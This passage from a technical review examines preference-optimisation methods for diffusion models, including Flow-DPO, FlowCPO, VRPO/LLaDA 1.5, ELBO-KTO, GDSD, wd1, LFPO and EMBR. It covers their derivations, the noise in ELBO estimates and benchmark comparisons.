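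With the direct translation, the videos developed visual artefacts and the policy exploited flaws in the reward model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a penalty too weak to constrain the policy at high noise levels. A constant weight made training more stable and improved visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. Dropping the $(1-t)^2$ factor departs less from theory than it seems to, because the factor comes from a version of Diffusion-DPO that had already replaced its derived weights with a constant.

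In *Linear-DPO*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive one objective for both diffusion and flow models. They argue that the log-sigmoid is poorly suited to image generation and replace it with a linear function, so that preference pairs keep contributing throughout training. They also update the reference policy slowly to follow the policy being trained. They report gains over earlier methods on three image models.

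Removing the log-sigmoid is risky, however. The loss becomes the preferred image's error minus the rejected image's, and Han and colleagues point out that it can fall without limit as the rejected image's error grows. When they tested such a loss on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a weight of 0.1 on the rejected images raised the GenEval score to 0.77, from 0.72 for training on preferred images alone. With a weight of 1, GenEval fell to 0.70 and ImageReward dropped from 1.03 to −0.28. With a weight of 10, training diverged. Unlikelihood training damages language models in a similar way.

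FlowCPO, Han and colleagues' method, adds both errors together in its loss, so the loss can't fall below zero. It fits the policy to preferred images and a mirrored version of the policy to rejected ones. Wherever the policy's velocity differs from that of a slowly updated copy, the mirrored version's velocity differs by the same amount in the opposite direction. Fitting the mirrored version to rejected images therefore pushes the policy away from them.

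Their main experiment compares the methods under one protocol, using preference pairs of images generated by the reference policy in one setting and images from a public dataset of other models' outputs in the other. The table gives GenEval scores and the accuracy of text rendered inside images, with results for the trained models averaged over five runs.

| Training | GenEval, own images | Text, own images | GenEval, others' images | Text, others' images |
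|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Preferred images only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Flow-DPO | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| FlowCPO | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

Flow-DPO benefited from rejected images when the model being trained had generated them. When the images came from other models, it barely improved on the starting model and did worse than imitating the preferred images. The results for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL fit the same pattern, since SDXL was trained on images from a closely related model. A model seems to learn little from being pushed away from mistakes it would not have made, but copying good images can help it whatever their source.

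## Does a bound on the likelihood work for diffusion language models?

Developers usually apply DPO to diffusion language models by replacing each intractable log-likelihood with an evidence lower bound (ELBO). They have done this with models of up to 100 billion parameters, and scores have usually risen where they measured the effect. But besides the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood, this method introduces a second error, because training can only estimate the ELBO from a few random masks. *LLaDA 1.5* treats the variance of these estimates as the main obstacle, although its experiments only partly support this.

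### How a masked diffusion model writes

At each step, the network in a masked diffusion language model uses the prompt and any visible tokens to predict a probability distribution for every masked position at once. The sampler fills in some of these positions and leaves the others masked for later steps. Unlike an autoregressive model, the network can use the text on both sides of a masked position.

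Filling in several tokens per step saves time, but the network predicts each one independently of the others. If an answer could be either "New York" or "Los Angeles", filling in both words in one step can produce "New Angeles".

The basic procedure picks at random which positions to fill in. Practical samplers often keep the predictions with the highest probability and mask the rest again, or divide the answer into blocks and complete them from left to right. Zhu and colleagues raised LLaDA's score on Math, a set of competition problems, from 26.6 to 42.2 by changing these settings, without any further training.

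### Scoring an answer with random masks

To compute the ELBO, one hides parts of a finished answer and checks how much probability the network gives to the hidden tokens. For an answer of $L$ tokens, pick a number $l$ from 1 to $L$, all equally likely, and mask a random set $M$ of $l$ positions. Then

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{l,\,M}\left[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{\setminus M})\right],$$

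where $y_{\setminus M}$ stands for the tokens that remain visible. Only $l$ tokens contribute to the sum, so the factor $L/l$ scales it up to the full length. An equivalent formula masks each token independently with probability $t$ and divides by $t$ instead. Zhu and colleagues use a fixed number of masks because the estimates then vary less.

The two-word answer from the earlier discussion of the ELBO shows how this works. Suppose the model gives the left word a probability of 0.6 when both words are masked, then gives the right word 0.5. In the other order, it gives the right word 0.4 and then the left word 0.25. The products are 0.3 and 0.1, as before.

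| Masked words | Chance of this draw | Estimate of the ELBO |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | log 0.6 + log 0.4 = −1.43 |
| Right word only | 25% | 2 × log 0.5 = −1.39 |
| Left word only | 25% | 2 × log 0.25 = −2.77 |

The average is −1.75, which is the ELBO, but no single draw gives that value. The estimates are much noisier for longer answers. If a draw masks one token of a 100-token answer, that token's log-probability is multiplied by 100. The estimate is then about −11 if the network gives the token a probability of 0.9, and about −230 if the probability is 0.1.

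This ELBO applies to the basic procedure, in which the order is random. DPO based on it therefore adjusts a different distribution of answers from the one a confidence-based sampler produces. The training usually carries over to that sampler, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

### Four noisy estimates

With an ELBO in place of each log-probability, the margin becomes

$$m = \beta\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y_w) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y_l) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big],$$

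and the loss is still $-\log\sigma(m)$, averaged over the preference pairs. Training replaces the four ELBOs with estimates, which gives an estimated margin $\hat{m}$. Each estimate is correct on average, so $\hat{m}$ is too.

The loss estimate is biased because the log-sigmoid is curved. Suppose the true margin is 2, and the estimate is 0 or 4 with equal probability. The loss at the true margin is 0.13, but the average of the losses at 0 and 4 is 0.36. The pair's weight in the gradient, $\sigma(-m)$, should be 0.12, but its average is 0.26. Training therefore gives too much weight to a pair that the model already ranks correctly. Averaging over more pairs reduces the random error in the loss but does not reduce this bias.

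Diffusion-DPO deliberately accepts the same bias when it moves its averages outside the log-sigmoid. ELBO-based DPO with one random mask per answer also accepts this bias, but for text. *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models* (Borso, Paglieri and colleagues, 2025) proposes D2-DPO, which derives a similar loss by treating generation as a continuous-time Markov chain, in which tokens change at random moments. It compares the rates of change under the policy and the reference policy. In a masked model, these rates differ only in the probabilities of the predicted tokens, so the comparison reduces to the difference between two ELBO estimates made with the same mask. The tests of D2-DPO used synthetic binary sequences, so they provide little evidence about language.

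### Bounding and reducing the error

Zhu and colleagues proved that the variance of the estimated margin limits both kinds of error in the loss:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{m})}\right], \qquad \text{variance from masking} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{m})\big].$$

The averages are over preference pairs, and dividing the masking variance by the number of pairs in a batch gives its contribution to the variance of the batch's loss. The proof relies on the log-sigmoid having a slope of at most 1, so an error in the margin can't cause a larger error in the loss.

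The published bound on the bias is loose when the variance is small. The second derivative of the log-sigmoid never exceeds 1/4 in magnitude, so the bias is at most one eighth of the variance. At a variance of 1, the bias is at most 0.125, whereas the published bound allows 1.

Variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO) combines three ways of making the margin less noisy. The simplest is to average each ELBO estimate over more masks. With $n$ independent masks, the estimate's variance is proportional to $1/n$, but the computation is proportional to $n$.

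VRPO also uses each masking level only once. The variance of an ELBO estimate has one part that comes from the choice of level and another that comes from the choice of mask at that level:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{V_{\mathrm{level}}}{n_{\mathrm{level}}} + \frac{V_{\mathrm{mask}}}{n_{\mathrm{level}}\,n_{\mathrm{mask}}}.$$

Here $n_{\mathrm{level}}$ is the number of levels and $n_{\mathrm{mask}}$ is the number of masks at each level. If both $V$ terms are 4, four masks at a single level give a variance of 5, while one mask at each of four levels gives a variance of 2 with the same amount of compute.

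The largest reduction comes from giving the policy and the reference policy the same masks. A mask that hides a rare name lowers both estimates, so most of the error disappears when one is subtracted from the other. At the start of training the two models are identical, so shared masks give a margin of exactly zero. Statisticians call this technique common random numbers. Zhu and colleagues call it antithetic sampling, a term that normally refers to draws whose errors have opposite signs.

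In their measurements, with four masks per ELBO, sharing masks between the models reduced the variance of the margin from 2,183.7 to 2.2. If all four ELBOs are equally noisy, then at their beta of 0.2 a single ELBO estimate had a standard deviation of about 117, while the difference between the two models' estimates from the same masks had a standard deviation of about 5.

### What LLaDA 1.5 gained

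Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA 1.5 by applying VRPO to LLaDA 8B Instruct, which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. They made one pass over 350,000 preference pairs, with eight masks per ELBO. About 35% of the pairs concerned creative writing, 18% factual questions and 14% mathematics. The run took about 405 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. They put this at less than 0.5% of the compute used for pre-training, even though eight masks require about eight times as much computation as one.

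| Benchmark | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.6 | 83.3 |
| Math (competition problems) | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 41.0 | 42.8 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 62.2 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge) | 37.0 | 35.7 |

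Most scores rose by a few points. Zhu and colleagues searched for the best sampler settings for each model and benchmark, so some of the smaller differences may reflect that search. Still, GSM8K, IFEval and Arena-Hard each improved by about four points or more, so ELBO-based DPO probably has some effect.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from comparing answers. The researchers replaced some of the preferred answers with outputs from stronger language models, and imitating those outputs might have helped too. They didn't run supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, although that method was a strong competitor in several of the image experiments.

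The benchmark results are also weak evidence of how close the ELBO is to the exact likelihood, because they don't measure that gap and a loose bound can still be useful for training. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) nevertheless cites the success of LLaDA 1.5 as evidence that the ELBO is a tight substitute.

### Is variance the explanation?

Zhu and colleagues changed one technique at a time to find out which of the three mattered. The table gives some of the results, and its margin and gradient columns show the variance that comes from random masks.

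| Masks per ELBO | Same masks for both models | Margin variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4, all at one level | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 4, at two levels | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
| 4, at four levels | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
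| 8, at eight levels | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 4, at four levels | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

Using eight masks instead of one gave higher scores on all nine benchmarks in the comparison. Among the runs with shared masks, GSM8K scores rose steadily as the margin variance fell.

The last row doesn't fit the idea that the variance of the margin is the main obstacle to training. If it were, the run with separate masks should have been by far the worst, because separate masks raised that variance nearly a thousandfold. Yet GSM8K fell by only 0.8 points and IFEval by 0.3, while Arena-Hard rose to 15.6, higher than in any other run. The model also scored higher than the one-mask model on eight of the nine benchmarks, although its margin variance was about 50 times as large.

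Separate masks are unlikely to expose the model to more varied data, though Zhu and colleagues suggest they may. The policy receives four random masks per answer in either case, and separate masks change only the inputs to the reference policy, which isn't trained.

The gradient offers a better explanation. As in ordinary DPO, the reference policy affects each pair's weight, here $\sigma(-\hat{m})$, but not the direction of the update. Sharing masks can therefore only make the weight more accurate, whereas adding masks makes the direction less noisy because it improves the estimates of the policy's ELBOs.

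With separate masks, the margin has a standard deviation of about 47, so the weight is close to 0 for about half of the pairs and close to 1 for the other half, almost at random. This wastes data, but the average update still points in roughly the right direction. The measured gradient variance was 10.6 with four separate masks and 13.0 with one shared mask, which agrees with this account, but Zhu and colleagues measured it in only one layer of the network.

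Noise of this size also makes DPO keep giving substantial weight to pairs that the model has already learned, much as unlikelihood training does. An accurate weight falls to 0.05 once a pair reaches a margin of 3, but with normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 47, the average weight at that margin is still 0.47. The extra weight may do no harm over one pass at a low learning rate, and could even explain the higher Arena-Hard score. A run with every weight fixed at 0.5 would test this explanation. In a longer run, the noise would remove the mechanism that stops DPO from lowering the probability of rejected answers without limit.

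The ablation has other weaknesses. It gives one score per setting, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the fall from 51.2 to 47.0 is about seven problems. The variances come from only 128 preference pairs. Going from one mask to four should divide the margin variance by 4, but the measured variance fell by a factor of 20, from 44.0 to 2.2. Either the estimates are unreliable, or the measurements used policies that had moved different distances from the reference.

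The results support using several masks, because this reduces noise in the direction of the update. They don't support the claim that the variance of the margin determines how well DPO works. Sharing masks is still sensible, since it adds no computation and keeps the weights accurate.

### More masks or more pairs?

In *LLaDA2.0* (2025), Bie, Cao and colleagues used DPO on much larger models, estimating each ELBO from only one random sample. They released two models, with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters, both converted from autoregressive models rather than trained from scratch.

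The conversion uses block diffusion, in which the model writes blocks of tokens from left to right and fills in the masked tokens within each block by diffusion. Kuleshov (2026) presents this in *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* as a way to generate text of flexible length. An autoregressive model is the special case with one token per block. Bie and colleagues gradually increased the block size to 4,096 tokens, trained at that size on a large body of text, and then reduced the block size to make generation efficient. The final models write 32 tokens per block.

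The ELBO for a block model sums one bound per block, each conditioned on the finished earlier blocks. With one token per block, only one order is possible, so the bound is exact. With 32 tokens per block, the order can vary only within each block, which should leave less room for a gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood than in a model that fills in a whole answer in any order.

After supervised fine-tuning, Bie and colleagues ran DPO on 1.5 million preference pairs with a beta of 0.1. The 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2 over 47 benchmarks, compared with 73.6 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a strong autoregressive model. Because the comparison is between finished models, it shows that a model trained using DPO with one sample can perform well, but not how much DPO contributed.

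There is a good argument for using one sample when preference pairs are plentiful. Suppose a batch contains $m$ pairs with $n$ masks each. If $V_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the variance between pairs and $V_1$ the variance from a single mask, the variance of the batch average is roughly

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(V_{\mathrm{data}} + \frac{V_1}{n}\right).$$

The computation is proportional to $mn$, the number of pairs times the number of masks per pair. For a fixed $mn = C$, the variance is $(nV_{\mathrm{data}} + V_1)/C$, which is lowest at $n = 1$, because a new pair reduces the noise from sampling both pairs and masks, while another mask on an old pair reduces only the masking noise. Extra masks are worth the computation when pairs are scarce or when the bias from the log-sigmoid is large. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of one mask with eight used the same number of pairs, so the run with eight masks also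 used about eight times as much computation.

### Learning from answers without a partner

Many products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for a single answer, which gives DPO no pair to compare. KTO, which takes its name from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, can use such labels. The version for diffusion models in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, ELBO-KTO, has the loss

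$$\lambda\,\Big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta\, s\,(\hat{r} - b)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the policy's estimated ELBO minus the reference policy's, $s$ is 1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of each kind of label. The baseline $b$ is the level above which an answer counts as more favoured than usual.

The baseline in standard KTO is the KL divergence between the two policies, which is intractable for a diffusion model. ELBO-KTO instead uses the average of $\hat{r}$ over the current batch, which requires no extra computation. This raised the win rate against the original model by between 5 and 9 points in three settings, compared with using no baseline. A batch average cannot replace the partition function, which differs from prompt to prompt, so DPO's derivation from RLHF does not apply to ELBO-KTO.

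The researchers trained LLaDA 8B Instruct with ELBO-KTO on two public datasets and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with those of the original model. ELBO-KTO won 65.9% of comparisons on the smaller dataset, which has about 13,500 training examples, and 62.3% on UltraFeedback. LLaDA 1.5 won 57.2% and 60.3% on the same prompts. The researchers acknowledge that ELBO-KTO had an advantage because its training data came from the same sources as the test prompts, so these results don't show that KTO is better than DPO. They also found that removing good answers from the training data hurt performance much more than removing bad ones.

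Training on UltraFeedback raised GSM8K accuracy from 79.5% to 82.8% and left the HumanEval score unchanged. Each example needs one policy evaluation and one reference evaluation per mask. This is half as many as a preference pair needs, and it roughly halves the memory for intermediate values.

In workshop slides from April 2026, the researchers reported a second test of the techniques from LLaDA 1.5, measured by win rates on the smaller dataset.

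| Change | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 2, 4 or 8 masks, each at its own level | 57.0%, 62.5%, 65.9% |
| 8 masks at 1, 4 or 8 levels | 66.0%, 64.6%, 65.9% |
| 8 masks, separate or shared between the models | 61.1%, 65.9% |

More masks helped again. Spreading them over different levels made no clear difference, although in theory it should reduce the variance. Sharing masks added almost five points, a clearer benefit than in LLaDA 1.5.

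The KTO loss may explain why sharing mattered more here. An example's weight in the KTO gradient is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, with $u = \beta s(\hat{r} - b)$. This is 0.25 when $u$ is zero but about 0.007 when $u$ is 5 or −5, so a large error in either direction almost removes the example from training. In DPO, large errors push the weight towards 0 or 1, so many noisy pairs still get nearly full weight.

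### Diffusion language models in 2026

VRPO's techniques have spread to other models and methods. *DIFFA-2* (2026) describes a diffusion language model that answers questions about speech and other sound. Its developers aligned it with VRPO, using four masks per ELBO and the same masks for the current and reference models. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reuses each mask for both models. Noise remains a concern outside DPO, and *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes unstable reinforcement learning to the high variance of ELBO estimates.

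Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AR-MAP*, avoid these estimates during training by using the diffusion model's autoregressive ancestor. They first train the ancestor with ordinary DPO, for which the log-ratio is exact. They then subtract its old weights from its new ones, multiply the difference by a constant and add the result to the diffusion model's weights. This works only if the two models have the same architecture, as they do when developers convert the autoregressive model into the diffusion model.

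The table compares the methods on SDAR-8B, a diffusion model derived from Qwen3-8B. The DPO and VRPO rows come from training the diffusion model directly. VRPO used eight masks per ELBO.

| Training | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 31.3 | 41.1 | 57.1 |
| DPO | 90.4 | 59.5 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| VRPO | 91.6 | 68.3 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| AR-MAP | 90.8 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |

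Plain ELBO-based DPO achieved most of the improvement. VRPO added another seven to nine points on the two chat benchmarks but little in mathematics. The chat gains are stronger evidence for its techniques than the Arena-Hard results in LLaDA 1.5. However, the chat scores count a tie with the original model as a win, which may inflate every method's gains.

AR-MAP had the highest average, but its multiplier differed from task to task. A multiplier of 4 was best for chat, while raising it from 2 to 3 cut GSM8K accuracy from 90.8% to 60.4%. Lin and colleagues choose the multiplier by checking how many training pairs the modified model ranks correctly. In 11 of 12 cases, this method picked the best of the multipliers they tried. The best single multiplier among those tested on all six benchmarks averaged 69.2, slightly below VRPO. A developer who wants one model for every task would therefore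 lose AR-MAP's advantage in scores, though the model would still take fewer resources to train.

Google took a different approach with DiffusionGemma, which *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on 10 June. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes it as a conversion of Gemma 4 with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. It refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and produces about 1,500 tokens per second on a single H100. The conversion used less than 10% of the number of tokens used to train the original model.

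DiffusionGemma's training has two stages, and neither is DPO. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to restore corrupted text using the context on both sides. The next stage combines reinforcement learning with sampler distillation, which trains the model to generate good text in fewer steps. Thakoor reports an average of about 20 tokens per pass through the network. For a model built for speed, this combination has an advantage over ELBO-based DPO, because reinforcement learning can reward the text that the fast sampler produces. The ELBO instead scores a finished answer, regardless of how many tokens the sampler fills in at once.

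## Can a model be aligned without computing the ratio?

Several methods try to train diffusion language models without relying on the log-ratio of whole answers. GDSD, wd1, LFPO and EMBR start from reinforcement learning with a numerical reward for each answer. GDSD, wd1 and EMBR also use the optimal-policy formula that DPO is based on. The drawback is that these methods need a source of rewards, and most also generate new answers throughout training.

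### The case against the ELBO

Most reinforcement-learning methods for these models follow PPO and weight each sampled answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the current policy and the older policy that generated it. Tang, Jiang and colleagues identify two errors that arise when ELBOs replace those probabilities. The first is the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability, and the second is the mismatch between the random-order model that the ELBO describes and the confidence-based sampler that generates the answers.

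Suppose the sampler produces a certain answer half of the time. In random order, the older policy would produce it with probability 0.2 and the current policy with probability 0.3. The correct weight for this answer is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, because the sampler produces it too often. The usual ratio is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, even with exact random-order likelihoods, so a tighter bound would not help. Some methods avoid both errors by scoring the denoising path that the sampler took, but their loss must cover every denoising step, which takes a lot of compute.

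Tang and colleagues warn that such errors can make training collapse, though most of their evidence comes from other work. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which noisy ratios cause sudden large gradients, the policy drifts, and the next ratios become even noisier.

In *DARE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran several methods in one codebase and saw some collapse. LLaDA's Countdown score fell from 16.8% to about 10% with three of them: SPG, the upper-bound method; BGPO, which also uses a bound; and d1, an early adaptation of GRPO. With Dream-7B, another diffusion model, SPG cut the HumanEval score from 57.9% to 17.7%. Yang and colleagues blame noise from using too few random masks. That doesn't fit their set-up well, because the bound-based methods used 16 masks per answer, while Coupled-GRPO, one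 of the most stable methods, effectively used two. The implementation also matters a great deal, since SPG's published average on Countdown is about 70%.

These failures all occurred in online reinforcement learning, and they are weaker evidence against using the ELBO in DPO, which is less exposed to them. An error of 3 in a log-ratio multiplies a PPO ratio by 20 before clipping. With a beta of 0.1, the same error shifts a DPO margin by only 0.3, which changes a new pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.43 or 0.57. DPO also doesn't require an estimate of how often the sampler would produce an answer. Bie and colleagues trained their 100-billion-parameter model with ELBO-based DPO, and to keep the transition stable they started at the learning rate on which fine-tuning had ended.

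### Teaching the model with a reweighted copy of itself

GDSD, short for guided denoiser self-distillation, moves the comparison from whole answers to the network's predictions for hidden tokens. The older policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, and each answer gets an advantage $A(y)$, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training then hides random tokens of each answer. With $\tilde y$ for the partly masked answer, the ideal model, or teacher, is

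$$p^*(y \mid x, \tilde y) \propto p_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x, \tilde y)\, \exp\big(\psi A(y)\big),$$

where $\psi$ sets the strength of the reward. This is the formula for the optimal policy again, applied to one masked text at a time. The probability of the hidden tokens is just a product of the network's predictions, so it is exact and cheap. The main term of the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, \tilde y)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x, \tilde y)} - \psi A(y)\right)^2\right],$$

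and a small second term keeps the policy near the reference policy. The loss compares predictions with a target, so it works for answers from any sampler.

The teacher also has a partition function, which the loss above leaves out. The omission matters at the paper's $\psi$ of 10. If half of the possible completions have an advantage of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the true teacher doubles the probability of the good ones, a log-ratio of 0.69, because their total probability can't exceed one. The target in the loss is a log-ratio of 5. A second version of GDSD avoids this conflict by subtracting the average log-probability over the vocabulary at each position, which removes the constant.

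Both versions are also limited because the network predicts each hidden token separately, while the reward depends on how the tokens combine. If both words of a city's name are hidden and the reward favours "New York" and "Los Angeles" over "New Angeles" and "Los York", no change to the separate predictions can favour both correct names over both mixed ones. The model can learn this preference only from masks that leave one of the words visible.

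GDSD still has to average over random masks, using two masked versions of each answer, or four for code. In practice it also divides the log-probabilities by the share of tokens masked, so the log-ratio inside the square becomes a one-mask estimate of the difference between two ELBOs. GDSD therefore computes much the same numbers as competing methods, but compares them with a target instead of turning them into a PPO ratio.

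The table gives accuracy for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, averaged over three answer lengths. ESPO is the ELBO-based method from *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*.

| Training | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 18.7 | 75.9 | 37.0 | 38.8 |
| SPG | 82.4 | 69.9 | 84.2 | 38.4 | 40.5 |
| ESPO | 86.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 | 39.5 | 42.7 |
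| GDSD | 89.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 40.6 | 42.0 |
| GDSD, centred | 91.0 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The gains over the best ELBO-based method are small on LLaDA but much larger on Dream-7B, where centred GDSD reached 91.4% on Sudoku and 83.5% on Countdown, against 71.8% and 66.8% for ESPO. Tang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy and took some of the competing scores from other papers, so differences of a point or two mean little.

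The runs don't show whether the ELBO's bias causes instability. Without centring, GDSD's reward on GSM8K also peaked early and then declined, although GDSD uses no PPO ratio. Dealing with the partition function seems to have mattered as much as removing the ratio.

### Weighting answers by their reward

A simpler method raises the likelihood of good answers and lowers that of bad ones without computing a ratio. *wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025) derives it by minimising the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the policy in training. The only part of that divergence that depends on the parameters is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the optimal policy's answers. Nobody can sample from the optimal policy, so the method samples from the older policy and weights each answer in proportion to $\exp(\psi A(y))$. It never needs to compute the older policy's likelihood, because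 the samples already come from that policy.

This derivation gives only positive weights, so it makes even bad answers slightly more likely. The wd1 loss adds a matching set of negative weights. For a group of $G$ answers,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{wd1}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \big(w_i^- - w_i^+\big) \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad w_i^{\pm} = \frac{\exp(\pm\psi A_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\pm\psi A_j)}.$$

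Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and $\psi$ is 1. The correct answer has a net weight of 0.37, which raises its likelihood, and each wrong answer has a net weight of −0.12. If all four answers earn the same reward, the weights cancel and nothing changes.

wd1's loss needs only the current policy's likelihood for each answer. GRPO needs up to three likelihoods because it also uses the older and reference policies. wd1 approximates its one likelihood with a method from d1, which hides the whole answer and part of the prompt, predicts every answer token in a single pass and multiplies the probabilities. A model that writes "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally often would then give each a probability of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) instead of 0.5.

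Tang, Dolga and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct separately on each task. The scores are for answers of up to 256 tokens.

| Training | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 19.5 | 76.7 | 32.4 |
| d1 | 17.6 | 25.8 | 78.2 | 34.4 |
| wd1 | 76.4 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 34.4 |

wd1 took 12,500 training steps to reach its Sudoku score, which was about 25% after 5,000 steps. Each step took 81 seconds on four A100 GPUs, compared with 104 for d1. wd1 also skipped d1's two hours of supervised fine-tuning. An extension, wd1++, trains the model on the intermediate guesses it makes while denoising as well as on its final answers. It reached 84.5% on GSM8K and 44.2% on MATH500 after only 20 training steps.

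The ablation results fit the theory poorly. When trained with positive weights alone, which is the loss that the derivation justifies, the model scored 13.7% on Countdown and 65.7% on GSM8K, both lower than before training. Most of the improvement came from the added negative weights, which carry the risk described earlier, that training lowers a bad answer's approximate likelihood without making the answer rarer. In the comparison by Tang, Jiang and colleagues, wd1 averaged 53.9% on Sudoku and 48.3% on Countdown, far behind GDSD.

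### Pushing individual token predictions

Likelihood-free policy optimisation (LFPO) works on the token predictions the model made while generating an answer. *Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment* (Kang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) borrows from flow matching by treating the predicted distribution for a masked token as a direction of movement from uncertainty towards a particular word.

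The method samples several answers per prompt, scores each with a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, and returns to some of the partly masked texts along each path. There it compares the policy's prediction $\pi_\theta$ with that of a slowly updated older copy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, and builds two targets:

$$\log \pi^{\pm} = \log \pi_{\mathrm{old}} \pm c\,\big(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\mathrm{old}}\big) + \text{constant}.$$

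Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the policy has raised one of them from 0.5 to 0.6. With $c = 2$, the positive target gives that token 0.69 and the negative target gives it 0.31. The loss is

$$r\,\mathrm{CE}(\pi^+, \pi_\theta) + (1-r)\,\mathrm{CE}(\pi^-, \pi_\theta),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the policy matches the target. After a success the policy continues in the direction it was moving, and after a failure it reverses. FlowCPO uses a similar mirrored policy for images.

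As printed, this loss cannot start training the policy, because the policy and its older copy begin as the same model. Both targets therefore equal the policy's own prediction, and the gradient is zero whatever the reward. Kang and colleagues say that varied rewards and the lagging copy break this equality, but with a zero gradient the policy never changes, so the two models stay identical. The working code presumably also uses the tokens of the sampled answers. Tang, Jiang and colleagues read LFPO this way and classify it as a reward-weighted cross-entropy method related to wd1.

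LFPO needs neither the likelihood of a whole answer nor an ELBO, but it does have to estimate an average over the denoising path. It does this by picking one point from each of several equal segments of the path. Kang and colleagues trained DiffuCoder on programming problems and the LLaDA 8B base model on reasoning, with five random seeds each. The strongest method they compared it with was AGRPO, which estimates likelihoods.

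| Training | Code, average of seven scores | Reasoning, average of six | Denoising steps, code | Denoising steps, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 57.2 | 332 | 1,202 |
| AGRPO | 60.6 ± 1.0 | 66.6 ± 1.0 | 336 | 1,226 |
| LFPO | 60.8 ± 0.2 | 67.1 ± 0.2 | 291 | 1,043 |

The two methods are about equally accurate, but LFPO's results vary less between seeds, its trained model needs about 13% fewer denoising steps than the original, and its training reached AGRPO's final accuracy 4.4 to 8 times faster. Using only the positive or only the negative target lowered both averages by about two points.

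### Matching gaps in reward

EMBR, or energy matching based realignment, stays closest to DPO. Shankar (2026), in *Energy Matching based Preference Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, starts from the fact that, at the optimum, an answer's log-ratio minus $r(x,y)/\beta$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. One version, EMBR-E, trains a small network to predict this constant. EMBR-C removes it by comparing two answers, as DPO does:

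$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}{\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

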